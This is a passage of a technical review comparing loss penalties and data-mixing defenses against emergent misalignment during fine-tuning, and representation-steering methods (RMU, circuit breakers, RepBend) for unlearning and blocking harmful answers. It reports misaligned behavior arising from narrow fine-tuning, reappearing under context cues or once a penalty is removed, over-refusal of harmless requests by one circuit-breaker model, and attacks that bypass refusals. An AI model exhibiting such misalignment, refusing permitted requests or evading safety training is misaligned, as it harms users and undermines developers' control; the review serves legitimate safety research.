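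Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty on each token should include the divergence of later tokens. The exact gradient for a whole answer penalizes each token for the divergence of every token that follows it, while the usual per-token loss penalizes it only for its own. Zhang and Ba report that counting later tokens does not help when models reason at length, and they recommend the per-token loss. Yao and colleagues restored the penalty for later tokens and improved their 30-billion-parameter model on all six benchmarks, but results for their two smaller models were mixed.

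## Which added penalties preserve alignment during fine-tuning, and at what cost?

Several companies let customers fine-tune a chatbot on their own examples. The model usually learns to imitate the example answers without a reward. The main objective is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of those answers. A few thousand flawed examples can change the model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write code with hidden security holes also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

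A penalty that keeps the model near its starting point should limit the spread of misalignment, but may also stop the model from learning what the customer wants to teach it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) measured both effects for five defenses.

### The test and the five defenses

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chatbots with 7 and 32 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen. Each of four datasets contained 6,000 flawed answers, which were either insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. In each run, they made one pass through 90% of a dataset and kept the rest for testing.

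GPT-4o-mini gave every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. General misalignment is the share of such answers on 24 open-ended questions (eight questions in three formats each). Narrow misalignment is the share on 30 held-out questions from the dataset's own subject. A good defense lowers general misalignment but leaves narrow misalignment high, because bad legal advice stands in here for any specialized behavior that a customer's data might teach.

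The KL penalty has the usual form,

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta_0$ is the reference model and $\lambda$ is the loss weight. Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the same flawed examples that the model was learning from, a choice that probably explains much of what follows.

A feature-distance penalty called LDIFS acts on representations instead of output probabilities:

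$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ joins together the representations at every fifth layer and every token position.

Preventive steering changes a model's representations during training instead of adding a term to the loss. It uses a persona vector $e$, the average difference between the model's representations under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful. During training, the code replaces the representation $h$ at one layer with $h + \alpha e$. Because the vector already supplies the bad trait, training shifts the parameters less toward it, and the developers remove the vector afterwards. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with words. Developers train the model with the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and leave it out in normal use.

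The remaining defense, interleaving, mixes harmless questions and answers into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues took these from WildGuardMix, a general instruction dataset, first at random and then by a score:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Each $L$ is a model's average loss per token on the answer, and $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average over several deliberately misaligned models that were not trained on the dataset under test. An answer scores high if it is likely under the aligned model but not under the misaligned ones. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent on ordinary questions. The final version therefore filters out answers with words such as "sorry" near the start.

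### How the KL weight trades general against narrow behavior

The table gives general misalignment and then narrow misalignment, both in percent, for the seven-billion-parameter model.

| KL weight | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
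| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 / 7.5 | 0.04 / 0.6 | 0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.04 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 2.7 |

On Code, a penalty weight of 0.03 removes 87% of the general misalignment and keeps almost all of the narrow behavior. On Legal, the same weight removes only 27% of the general misalignment. Raising it to 0.1 removes 88% but eliminates 60% of the narrow behavior. For both Legal and Security, no tested weight removes half of the general misalignment while keeping half of the narrow behavior. A provider that tuned the weight on Code and applied it to a customer's legal data would get little protection.

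Most of the change happens between 0.03 and 0.1, so a finer sweep of that range might find a better compromise. At 0.3, the model learns very little from the legal data. Its low general misalignment is unsurprising, because a model that was not fine-tuned at all would score just as well.

Kaczér and colleagues chose 0.1 for their main comparison using the same questions on which they then reported results, which could make every tuned method look better than it is. The KL results in the main comparison match those in the sweep for three of the four datasets, but for Legal the comparison lists general misalignment of 2.2% and the sweep lists 3.0%. Nearly all the scores come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

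The following table shows the smaller model's results with the chosen settings, averaged over the four datasets. The last column is accuracy on arithmetic with addition and multiplication swapped, a harmless task described below.

| Defense | General misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent general answers | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.0% |
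| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Feature distance, weight 1 | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 29.4% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% random data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| 5% selected data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 36.1% |

Selected data worked best overall. It reduced general misalignment by about as much as preventive steering without limiting the narrow behavior, although the resulting model's answers were less coherent than the KL-trained model's.

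The 32-billion-parameter model is a somewhat cleaner test because Kaczér and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on the smaller one. Without a defense, its general misalignment averaged 30.3%. The KL penalty cut this to 2.8% but also more than halved the narrow behavior. With 5% added data, selected data cut misalignment to 4.5% and random data to 5.2%, so the advantage of careful selection had nearly disappeared. Selection without the refusal filter did worse than random choice, at 11.3%. With 50% added data, selected data reached 0.3% and random data 1.0%. These results therefore support adding data more strongly than they support this method of selecting it.

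### Costs on harmless tasks

To test whether the defenses block ordinary learning, Kaczér and colleagues built a task in which the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators have changed meaning. In the simplest version, $+$ means multiply and $\times$ means add. After training without a penalty, the model answered 30% to 38% of problems correctly across three versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their normal meanings, the penalty did no harm.

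A weight of 0.1 should not be this destructive if the code averages the penalty over tokens, as it does the main loss. With the forward KL, the total loss at one token position is, up to a constant,

$$-\sum_v \big(q(v) + \lambda\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\big) \ln \pi(v)$$

where $q$ gives the frequencies in the training data. This is smallest at

$$\pi(v) = \frac{q(v) + \lambda\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{1+\lambda}$$

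At $\lambda = 0.1$ the trained token would keep at least 91% of the probability. The reverse KL has no such simple formula, but with two possible answers it also leaves most of the probability on the trained answer unless the reference model gives that answer a probability below about one in 500 million. A complete failure suggests either that the penalty was on a larger scale, perhaps because the code summed it over tokens, or that training stopped well short of the optimum. The comparison also includes only this KL weight, so a weaker penalty might have let the model learn the task.

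The result was different on a more realistic task, answering reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in chatbot training. Before fine-tuning, the model got no exact matches. Fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6% without a penalty and to 44.6% with the KL penalty. The answers are passages copied from the text, so the reference model may already have given them a reasonable probability. With swapped operators, it would have given a high probability to a different answer.

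The defenses behaved differently again in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with three seeds per setting and 100 test problems.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% |
| No defense | 90.7% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.3 | 78.3% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 61.3% |
| Preventive steering, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.0% |
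| Preventive steering, $\alpha = 5$ | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| 5% random data | 91.3% |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues had found no effect from KL weights up to 0.01 on a similar task, but these larger weights clearly impaired learning. Preventive steering did far worse than in supervised fine-tuning, probably because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers and the evil vector corrupts them. The experiment measured only how well the model learned mathematics, so it doesn't show whether any of the defenses prevents emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning.

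### A comparison in which the KL penalty won

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about added data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and allowed each defense about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Weighting them more heavily in the loss improved alignment but made the model worse at the narrow task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better trade-off curve, and longer training improved it further. Only direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did as well.

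They also tested several ways of protecting the model's internals:

- A representation penalty took the mean squared difference between the trained and reference models' representations of the alignment examples, at every layer.
- Gradient projection removed from each task gradient $g$ the part that lay along the gradient $a$ of the alignment examples, leaving $g - \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\,a$. It had no obvious weight to tune.
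- O-LoRA trained separate sets of added parameters for the alignment examples and the task, and kept the two sets at right angles.
- Safe LoRA projected the parameter changes onto directions derived from the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version.

None of these matched the KL penalty on medical advice. O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots.

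The ranking changed in a second experiment, which trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using data in which every user who proposed an answer was right. The model got better at mathematics but became more willing to confirm wrong answers, including ones about geography and medicine. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting users about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and honesty, and the KL and representation penalties also looked promising. The confidence intervals were wide even with six seeds, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain.

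### What could reconcile the results

The two studies computed the KL penalty on different data. Kaczér and colleagues used the flawed training examples, so their penalty directly opposed the narrow behavior they wanted to keep, and any effect on everyday questions was indirect. The Azarbal study used separate alignment examples, which left the model freer to change its medical answers. This would explain why that model kept more of the narrow behavior.

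The added data differed too, though hardly in amount. Five percent of the 5,400 training examples in the Kaczér study is 270, close to the 300 that Azarbal and colleagues used. The quality of the answers is a more likely explanation. The forward KL on a set of prompts is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\ln \pi(y)]$$

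The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the second is the cross-entropy loss on answers sampled from the reference model. Mixing in the reference model's answers is therefore, on average, the same as adding a forward KL penalty. A reader of *Selective Generalization* made a similar point and asked why the two methods gave such different results. One of its authors replied that the added answers did not come from the reference model, and that some of them were well aligned only compared with a worse alternative. The KL penalty used the same prompts but took its targets from the reference model, so it did not train on those answers.

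Kaczér and colleagues tested a version of interleaving in which the reference model wrote the added answers. At a 5% dose, general misalignment in the smaller model averaged 2.4%, compared with 2.2% when the added answers came from the dataset. In the larger model, using the reference model's answers reduced the share of incoherent responses from 7.4% to 1.8%, but misalignment was about the same. The source of the answers may matter little for alignment when the dataset's answers are already good.

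Other evidence suggests that data quality matters. *DataRx* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on mathematics mixed with varying shares of safety data. Adding more safety data from BeaverTails made the models less safe, while a small amount from Aegis substantially reduced successful attacks. Azarbal and colleagues likewise found that mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better than mixing in their original examples.

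Alignment data mostly protected subjects similar to those it covered. In a toy experiment, a model learned to color points according to a trigger word, then learned to reverse the colors for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data mostly taught the model just that word. Adding five restored more of the category and sometimes helped others, but words about negative emotions, which were closest in meaning to the retrained words, recovered slowly.

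Scoring may also explain some of the disagreement. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer with an alignment score below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues set the limit at 30, so an answer scoring 50 would count as misaligned only in the first study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which misalignment rates for identical answers shifted substantially depending on the judge or threshold. Kaczér and colleagues, however, repeated some of their scoring with the larger GPT-4o and found that the ranking of methods held, although the absolute scores could change.

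However, computing the KL penalty on separate data does not always work. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty on neutral instruction data with three other established defenses in nine experiments. The KL penalty did worst on average, even though they picked the best of three weights for it in each experiment. The training data taught two traits at once, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice. A good method had to let the first trait spread to new subjects while stopping the second, but a KL penalty on neutral data opposes both.

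Riché and colleagues argue that tests of narrow against general misalignment make such a penalty look better than it is, because any method that stops learning from spreading scores well on them. This criticism applies to both of the earlier comparisons, and it matters in practice because customers usually want a model to apply what it has learned to new questions. A direct test would use the same prompts and the same reference-model answers for the KL penalty and the mixed-in data, then measure how well a desired trait that should generalize does so.

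### Limiting the penalty to safety-relevant tokens

A KL penalty can be made less obstructive by applying it only to tokens that matter for safety. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for such tokens by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version on refusals of harmful requests. They kept the 50 tokens whose average probability was most increased in the safety-trained model, among them "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the base model reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 33.5% to 0.5%. Boosting 50 random tokens had no such effect.

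Their penalty compares the two models' probabilities over these tokens alone. The target at each position is

$$p_{\text{safe}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\, V(v)}{\sum_{v'} p_{\text{ref}}(v')\, V(v')}$$

where $V(v)$ is the token's average increase, or zero for tokens outside the list. The penalty leaves the model free to change the relative probabilities of all other tokens.

Wang and colleagues also address a weakness of computing the KL on harmful training examples. Once the reference model has read a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, it becomes less likely to refuse, which makes it a poor guide where it is needed. They therefore mix in the reference model's predictions from a second pass that omits the user's request. The second pass gets more weight when the model in training seems less likely to refuse, and its effect fades after the first tokens of the answer.

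They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to classify news articles, using data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, and added the changes one at a time. The middle columns show the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled in two standard test sets.

| Penalty | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on all tokens | 36.7% | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Safety tokens only | 25.9% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
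| Tokens weighted by importance | 18.9% | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Second reference pass added | 6.7% | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Effect fades with position | 5.8% | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped, but on HarmBench most of the improvement came from the better reference. Each change also alters the size of the penalty, so the versions may have different best weights. For the final version, a loss weight of 3 was safest, and weights above 5 began to interfere with the task. That is less than twice the safest weight, although Wang and colleagues describe the usable range as broad.

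### Why one representation penalty failed and another worked

The feature-distance penalty in the Kaczér study had almost no effect. On Legal, general misalignment stayed between 25.3% and 26.9% for every weight from 0.01 to 1, against 25.3% with no penalty, and the narrow behavior did not change either. These flat results are therefore not evidence that the method is easy to tune. The weights may have been too small for the scale of the term.

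There is also evidence that limiting the overall change in a model's representations protects safety poorly, even when the limit holds. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its representations could move. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance they had moved stayed nearly constant, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Many different changes have the same size, and training produced one that restored the harmful behavior.

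Lu and colleagues instead restrain a single representation, the one at the last token of the prompt in the final layer, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. For a few harmful requests, called anchors, the auxiliary term is the squared distance between the trained and reference models' versions of this vector:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_k) \rVert_2^2$$

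They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to judge the sentiment of film reviews, again with 10% harmful examples.

| Weight | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.8% | 94.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 93.8% |
| 200 | 4.1% | 92.9% |

They report that the method works well for weights from 10 to 100, but that a weight of 5 is too weak. These results used eight anchors, but even one reduced harmful answers to about 6%. Applying the same penalty at an earlier layer failed, leaving between 56% and 77% of answers harmful, because the later layers could undo its effect. This may be another reason LDIFS, which constrains layers throughout the model, did so little.

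This penalty's tenfold usable range is much wider than any in the KL sweep above, but it addresses an easier problem. In the final layer, the representations of harmful requests are similar to each other and far from those of ordinary requests, so the penalty rarely conflicts with the task. Anchors made of harmful requests may not cover emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to ordinary questions. Lu and colleagues also ran this sweep on only one model and one task.

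### Whether the protection lasts

A KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model only while it is part of the loss. If a developer removes it and continues training on the same data, the main objective's gradient pushes the model toward whatever solution the penalty was preventing.

According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026), a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the parameters than misalignment in only one subject, and is more stable. A provider can keep the penalty on only if it controls all later training, which it gives up by releasing the model's parameters.

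Stopping training early is simpler than adding a penalty because there is no loss weight to tune. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that general misalignment mostly rises as the loss on the narrow data falls, and that this relationship held when they changed the learning-rate schedule. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. It worked for insecure code but not for medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Code was also the easiest dataset to protect in the KL sweep. A penalty is worth tuning only if it gives a better trade-off than an early checkpoint, but Kaczér and colleagues did not include early stopping among their five defenses.

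Added data has a different weakness, because the model can still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the figure was 25%. Models trained with inoculation prompting also became misaligned when given similar cues. The researchers did not test a KL penalty, so it may or may not have the same problem.

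The mixture with 90% insecure code is close to the one in the Kaczér study, which had about 95% flawed examples. The low misalignment rates that study found with interleaving could therefore also hide misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Another reason for caution is that in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of the effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned.

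## How sensitive are losses that steer a model's internal representations?

Some safety methods push certain internal representations away from their original values so that the model can no longer use hazardous knowledge or complete a harmful answer, whereas most of the penalties above keep the model close to where it started. Like Jin and colleagues' unlearning objective, these methods combine a forget loss with a retain loss, but they compute both on representations. The developer must choose the relative weight of the two losses, and usually also how far to push the representations and at which layer.

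RMU, circuit breakers and RepBend are three methods that train a model by changing its internal representations. They differ mainly in how their losses specify that change, which explains much of how hard each is to tune.

### RMU and the length of its target

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and a test of hazardous knowledge. The test has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. After successful unlearning, a model should score about 25% on the test, the rate for random guessing, and keep its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

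The RMU loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_r) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the trained model's representation at one chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, $x_f$ is hazardous text and $x_r$ is ordinary text. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The forget loss pulls the representations of all hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, at a distance $c$ from the origin. Later layers then receive almost the same input for every hazardous question, and the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The retain loss, with weight $\alpha$, penalizes any difference between $h$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ on ordinary text. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

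Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied how $c$ and the choice of layer interact. They used the chatbot Zephyr-7B and set $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. At layer 7, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 28.8% and lowered MMLU only from 58.1% to 56.8%. They then tried every layer from 3 to 31 with the same $c$. RMU worked well up to layer 10 but poorly at later layers.

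The forget loss failed to converge in the later layers because of the length of the representations. They were already longer than 6.5, and their length did not change during training. In the early layers, the representations were shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length.

A simplified calculation shows why $c$ has to be large compared with the representation. Suppose training adds $cu$ to a representation $h$ that is at right angles to $u$. The cosine between the result and $u$ is then

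$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + \lVert h \rVert^2}}$$

| Length of $h$ | Cosine with $c = 6.5$ | Cosine with $c = 5\lVert h \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 6.5 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

When $h$ has length 20, the result still points mostly in the direction of $h$, so later layers can still use the hazardous content. The actual loss also rewards removing $h$ altogether, but this is probably harder to learn because the model would have to cancel a different vector for each passage using only three layers.

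Huu-Tien and colleagues found that raising $c$ lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions faster, but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a very large $c$ for every layer.

Their Adaptive RMU replaces $c$ with $\beta \lVert h_{\text{ref}}(x_f) \rVert$, so the target's length is always a fixed multiple of the length of the passage's original activation vector. They tried $\beta$ values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and used 5, which gives the last column of the table. At layers 11 to 31, this lowered average accuracy by 15.6% on biosecurity and 9.6% on cybersecurity compared with ordinary RMU.

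At layer 7, where the original method already worked, the gain was smaller. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 28.8% to 23.7%, which is about chance, but MMLU also fell, from 56.8% to 55.0%. The two versions may be at different points on similar trade-off curves at this layer.

The adaptive target reduces tuning because one value of $\beta$ can work for many layers, whereas $c$ needs a separate search at each. It also makes the retain weight easier to reuse across models. If a model's representations are twice as long, both adaptive terms quadruple and their balance stays the same. With a fixed $c$, the forget loss does not scale this way. Huu-Tien and colleagues acknowledge that they still chose $\beta$ by grid search, and $\alpha$ stays fixed unless the algorithm learns it during training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both the fixed and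 adaptive versions as baselines.

The target's direction matters as well as its length. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. Training still removed the hazardous knowledge, but the resulting models also scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Changing the target direction may therefore change behavior unrelated to the knowledge being removed.

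### How large the retain weight should be

A retain weight of 1,200 is less extreme than it looks because the two terms start at very different sizes. If a representation has length 2 and is at right angles to a target of length 6.5, the forget loss starts at $2^2 + 6.5^2 \approx 46$, while the retain loss starts at zero. With a weight of 1,200, the retain term reaches 46 once the representations of ordinary text have moved by about 0.2, a tenth of their length. With a weight of 7, they would have to move by about 2.6, which is more than their length.

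Published weights nevertheless cover this whole range. Li and colleagues also describe CUT, a method similar to RMU that replaces the random target with a shift toward ignorance. They take the model's representation of a prompt that calls it a novice in a hazardous subject and subtract its representation of a prompt that calls it an expert. The target is the original representation plus 50 times this difference. They chose a retain weight of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, a larger chatbot.

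The length of the representations cannot explain this 700-fold difference by itself. CUT builds its target from the model's own representations, so doubling their length quadruples both loss terms. Other differences between the models must matter, such as how strongly a change on hazardous text affects ordinary text. Each model may also have tolerated a wide range of weights. Li and colleagues do not plot results against the weight, so this possibility remains open. They describe a search over powers of ten from 1 to 10,000, but neither chosen value is one of these, so they presumably refined the search.

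Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues give more direct evidence of sensitivity in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024). They applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and searched over five retain weights from 1 to 10,000, layers between 3 and 17, and five training lengths. Most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly damaged its general abilities. They settled on a retain weight of 1,000, layer 3 and 250 batches.

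They kept RMU's default settings for everything else, which probably made the search harder. If the default target length $c$ was shorter than Llama's representations at the deeper layers, no retain weight could have made RMU effective there, so a poor target length, rather than a poor balance between the two losses, may have caused some of the failures.

Losses on outputs can be just as difficult to balance. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested gradient difference, which uses a forget loss to make hazardous text less likely and a retain loss to make ordinary text more likely. The forget loss dominated until they greatly increased the retain loss's weight, after which the method became competitive with RMU. Their text gives the successful weight as 400, but their table lists 40 as the selected value and 100 as the highest one tried, so it is unclear which weight would reproduce the result.

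Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, used RMU as a baseline for blocking harmful answers, with a retain weight of only 3. The average score on eight tests of general ability fell from 59.2 to 47.3 for Mistral-7B and from 67.1 to 54.8 for Llama-3-8B. These drops are much larger than those Li and colleagues or Huu-Tien and colleagues report. The low weight is a plausible cause, but the data and the goal also differed.

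Even a well-chosen weight protects only what the retain text covers. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, because retain text too close to the hazardous material helped the model relearn it. CUT lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score by 1.5 points, but it lowered the virology score from 52.4% to 22.9% and the computer security score from 63.0% to 50.0%. A developer who tuned the weight using only the overall score would have missed most of this damage.

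### Circuit breakers and their schedule

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop a model from completing harmful answers even when an attacker has bypassed its refusals. They write that RMU's loss needs extensive tuning of the target length. Their own loss has no target length, because it asks only that the representation of harmful text turn away from its original direction:

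$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{ref}}(x_s),\, h(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert h_{\text{ref}}(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The rerouting loss $L_s$ is 1 when the trained model represents harmful text in the same direction as the original model did, and 0 once the two representations are at right angles. Increasing the angle further does not lower the loss. The retain loss $L_r$ is the distance that representations of ordinary text have moved.

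The weights change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is $c_s L_s + c_r L_r$, where

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps, the weights are as follows.

| Step | Rerouting weight | Retain weight | Retain ÷ rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Training focuses first on breaking the harmful representations, then gradually shifts toward restoring the ordinary ones. Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ for Mistral-7B and $\alpha = 10$ for Llama-3-8B. Yousefpour and colleagues used $\alpha = 15$ when they trained circuit breakers as a baseline.

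These values of $\alpha$ all give the same balance between the two terms, because $\alpha$ multiplies both and cancels from their ratio, which is always $t/(2T - t)$. Raising $\alpha$ makes the whole loss larger, but Yousefpour and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales its steps and so largely cancels such a change. In such a setup, the learning rate and the number of steps probably matter much more than $\alpha$.

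The cosine makes the rerouting loss independent of the length of a model's representations, but the retain loss still depends on it. If the representations are twice as long, the same relative change in the representations of ordinary text produces twice the retain loss, so the schedule would favor retention more strongly. Dividing the retain loss $L_r$ by the length of the original representation would remove this dependence.

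Across ten kinds of attack, circuit breakers lowered the attacks' average success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of 10, barely changed. Other researchers later re-evaluated circuit breakers and found that the original tests had overestimated how well they resist attacks.

### What happened when the loss changed

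Zou and colleagues also trained Llama with other forget losses. The RMU loss did not converge. A loss that pulled representations toward a new random vector at every step also failed when the vectors were centered on zero. It worked when all their entries were positive, with 9.7% of attacks succeeding. The cosine loss did best, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding and the same MT-Bench score of 8.0.

The two kinds of random vector probably give different results because vectors with positive entries share a general direction, so successive steps pull mostly the same way. If each entry is uniform between 0 and 1, two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Vectors centered on zero average out to zero, so successive steps pull in directions that cancel.

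On Mistral, the RMU loss did converge, and it blocked more attacks than the cosine loss. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with RMU and 7.0% with cosine. But RMU also lowered the MT-Bench score more, from the original model's 7.6 to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for cosine. With only one result per loss, it is unclear which has the better trade-off curve between attack success and MT-Bench score. The results do show that a loss can train successfully on one model and fail on another of similar size.

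Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a usable setting for RMU on Llama at layer 3, so the failure on Llama doesn't prove that RMU can't work there. Zou and colleagues applied their losses at layers 10 and 20, where a fixed target is more likely to be too short.

The training data also affected the balance. Llama already refused many harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues included examples of refusals in the retain set. Without them, the attack success rate fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but MT-Bench fell from 8.0 to 7.7. They also trained the circuit breaker on harmful answers without the requests that led to them, to cover text that appears after refusal has failed. Leaving these out raised the attack success rate to 5.8%. A loss weight tuned on one mixture of data may therefore be wrong for another.

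Two versions of the same method can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. Yousefpour and colleagues compared the circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues released for Llama-3-8B with their own version, trained with different data and settings. Attacks succeeded at similar rates, 8.0% and 8.6%, but the released model complied with only 52.4% of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, while the retrained one complied with 89.2%.

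### RepBend's four terms

Yousefpour and colleagues' own method, RepBend, has the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert_2 - \alpha \lVert v_u \rVert_2 - \beta \cos(A_u) + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The vector $v_s$ is the change in the model's representations of safe text, and $v_u$ is the change for unsafe text. The set $A_u$ contains representations of unsafe requests, and $\cos(A_u)$ is the average cosine between all pairs in the set.

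- The first term prevents training from disturbing how the model represents safe text, including refusals of harmful requests.
- The second rewards moving unsafe text far from its original representation, so that the model cannot process it as before.
- The third keeps the model from answering harmful requests with random or inconsistent text. It draws their representations together, which Yousefpour and colleagues expect to produce a consistent refusal.
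- The KL penalty protects general abilities and applies only to safe text.

The RepBend paper uses $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, chosen after trying 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for each. The search also covered three batch sizes, three learning rates, four training lengths and several groups of layers. A full joint search over everything except the layers would take 4,500 runs per model. The paper reports that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the loss weights, and that finding good ones takes real effort.

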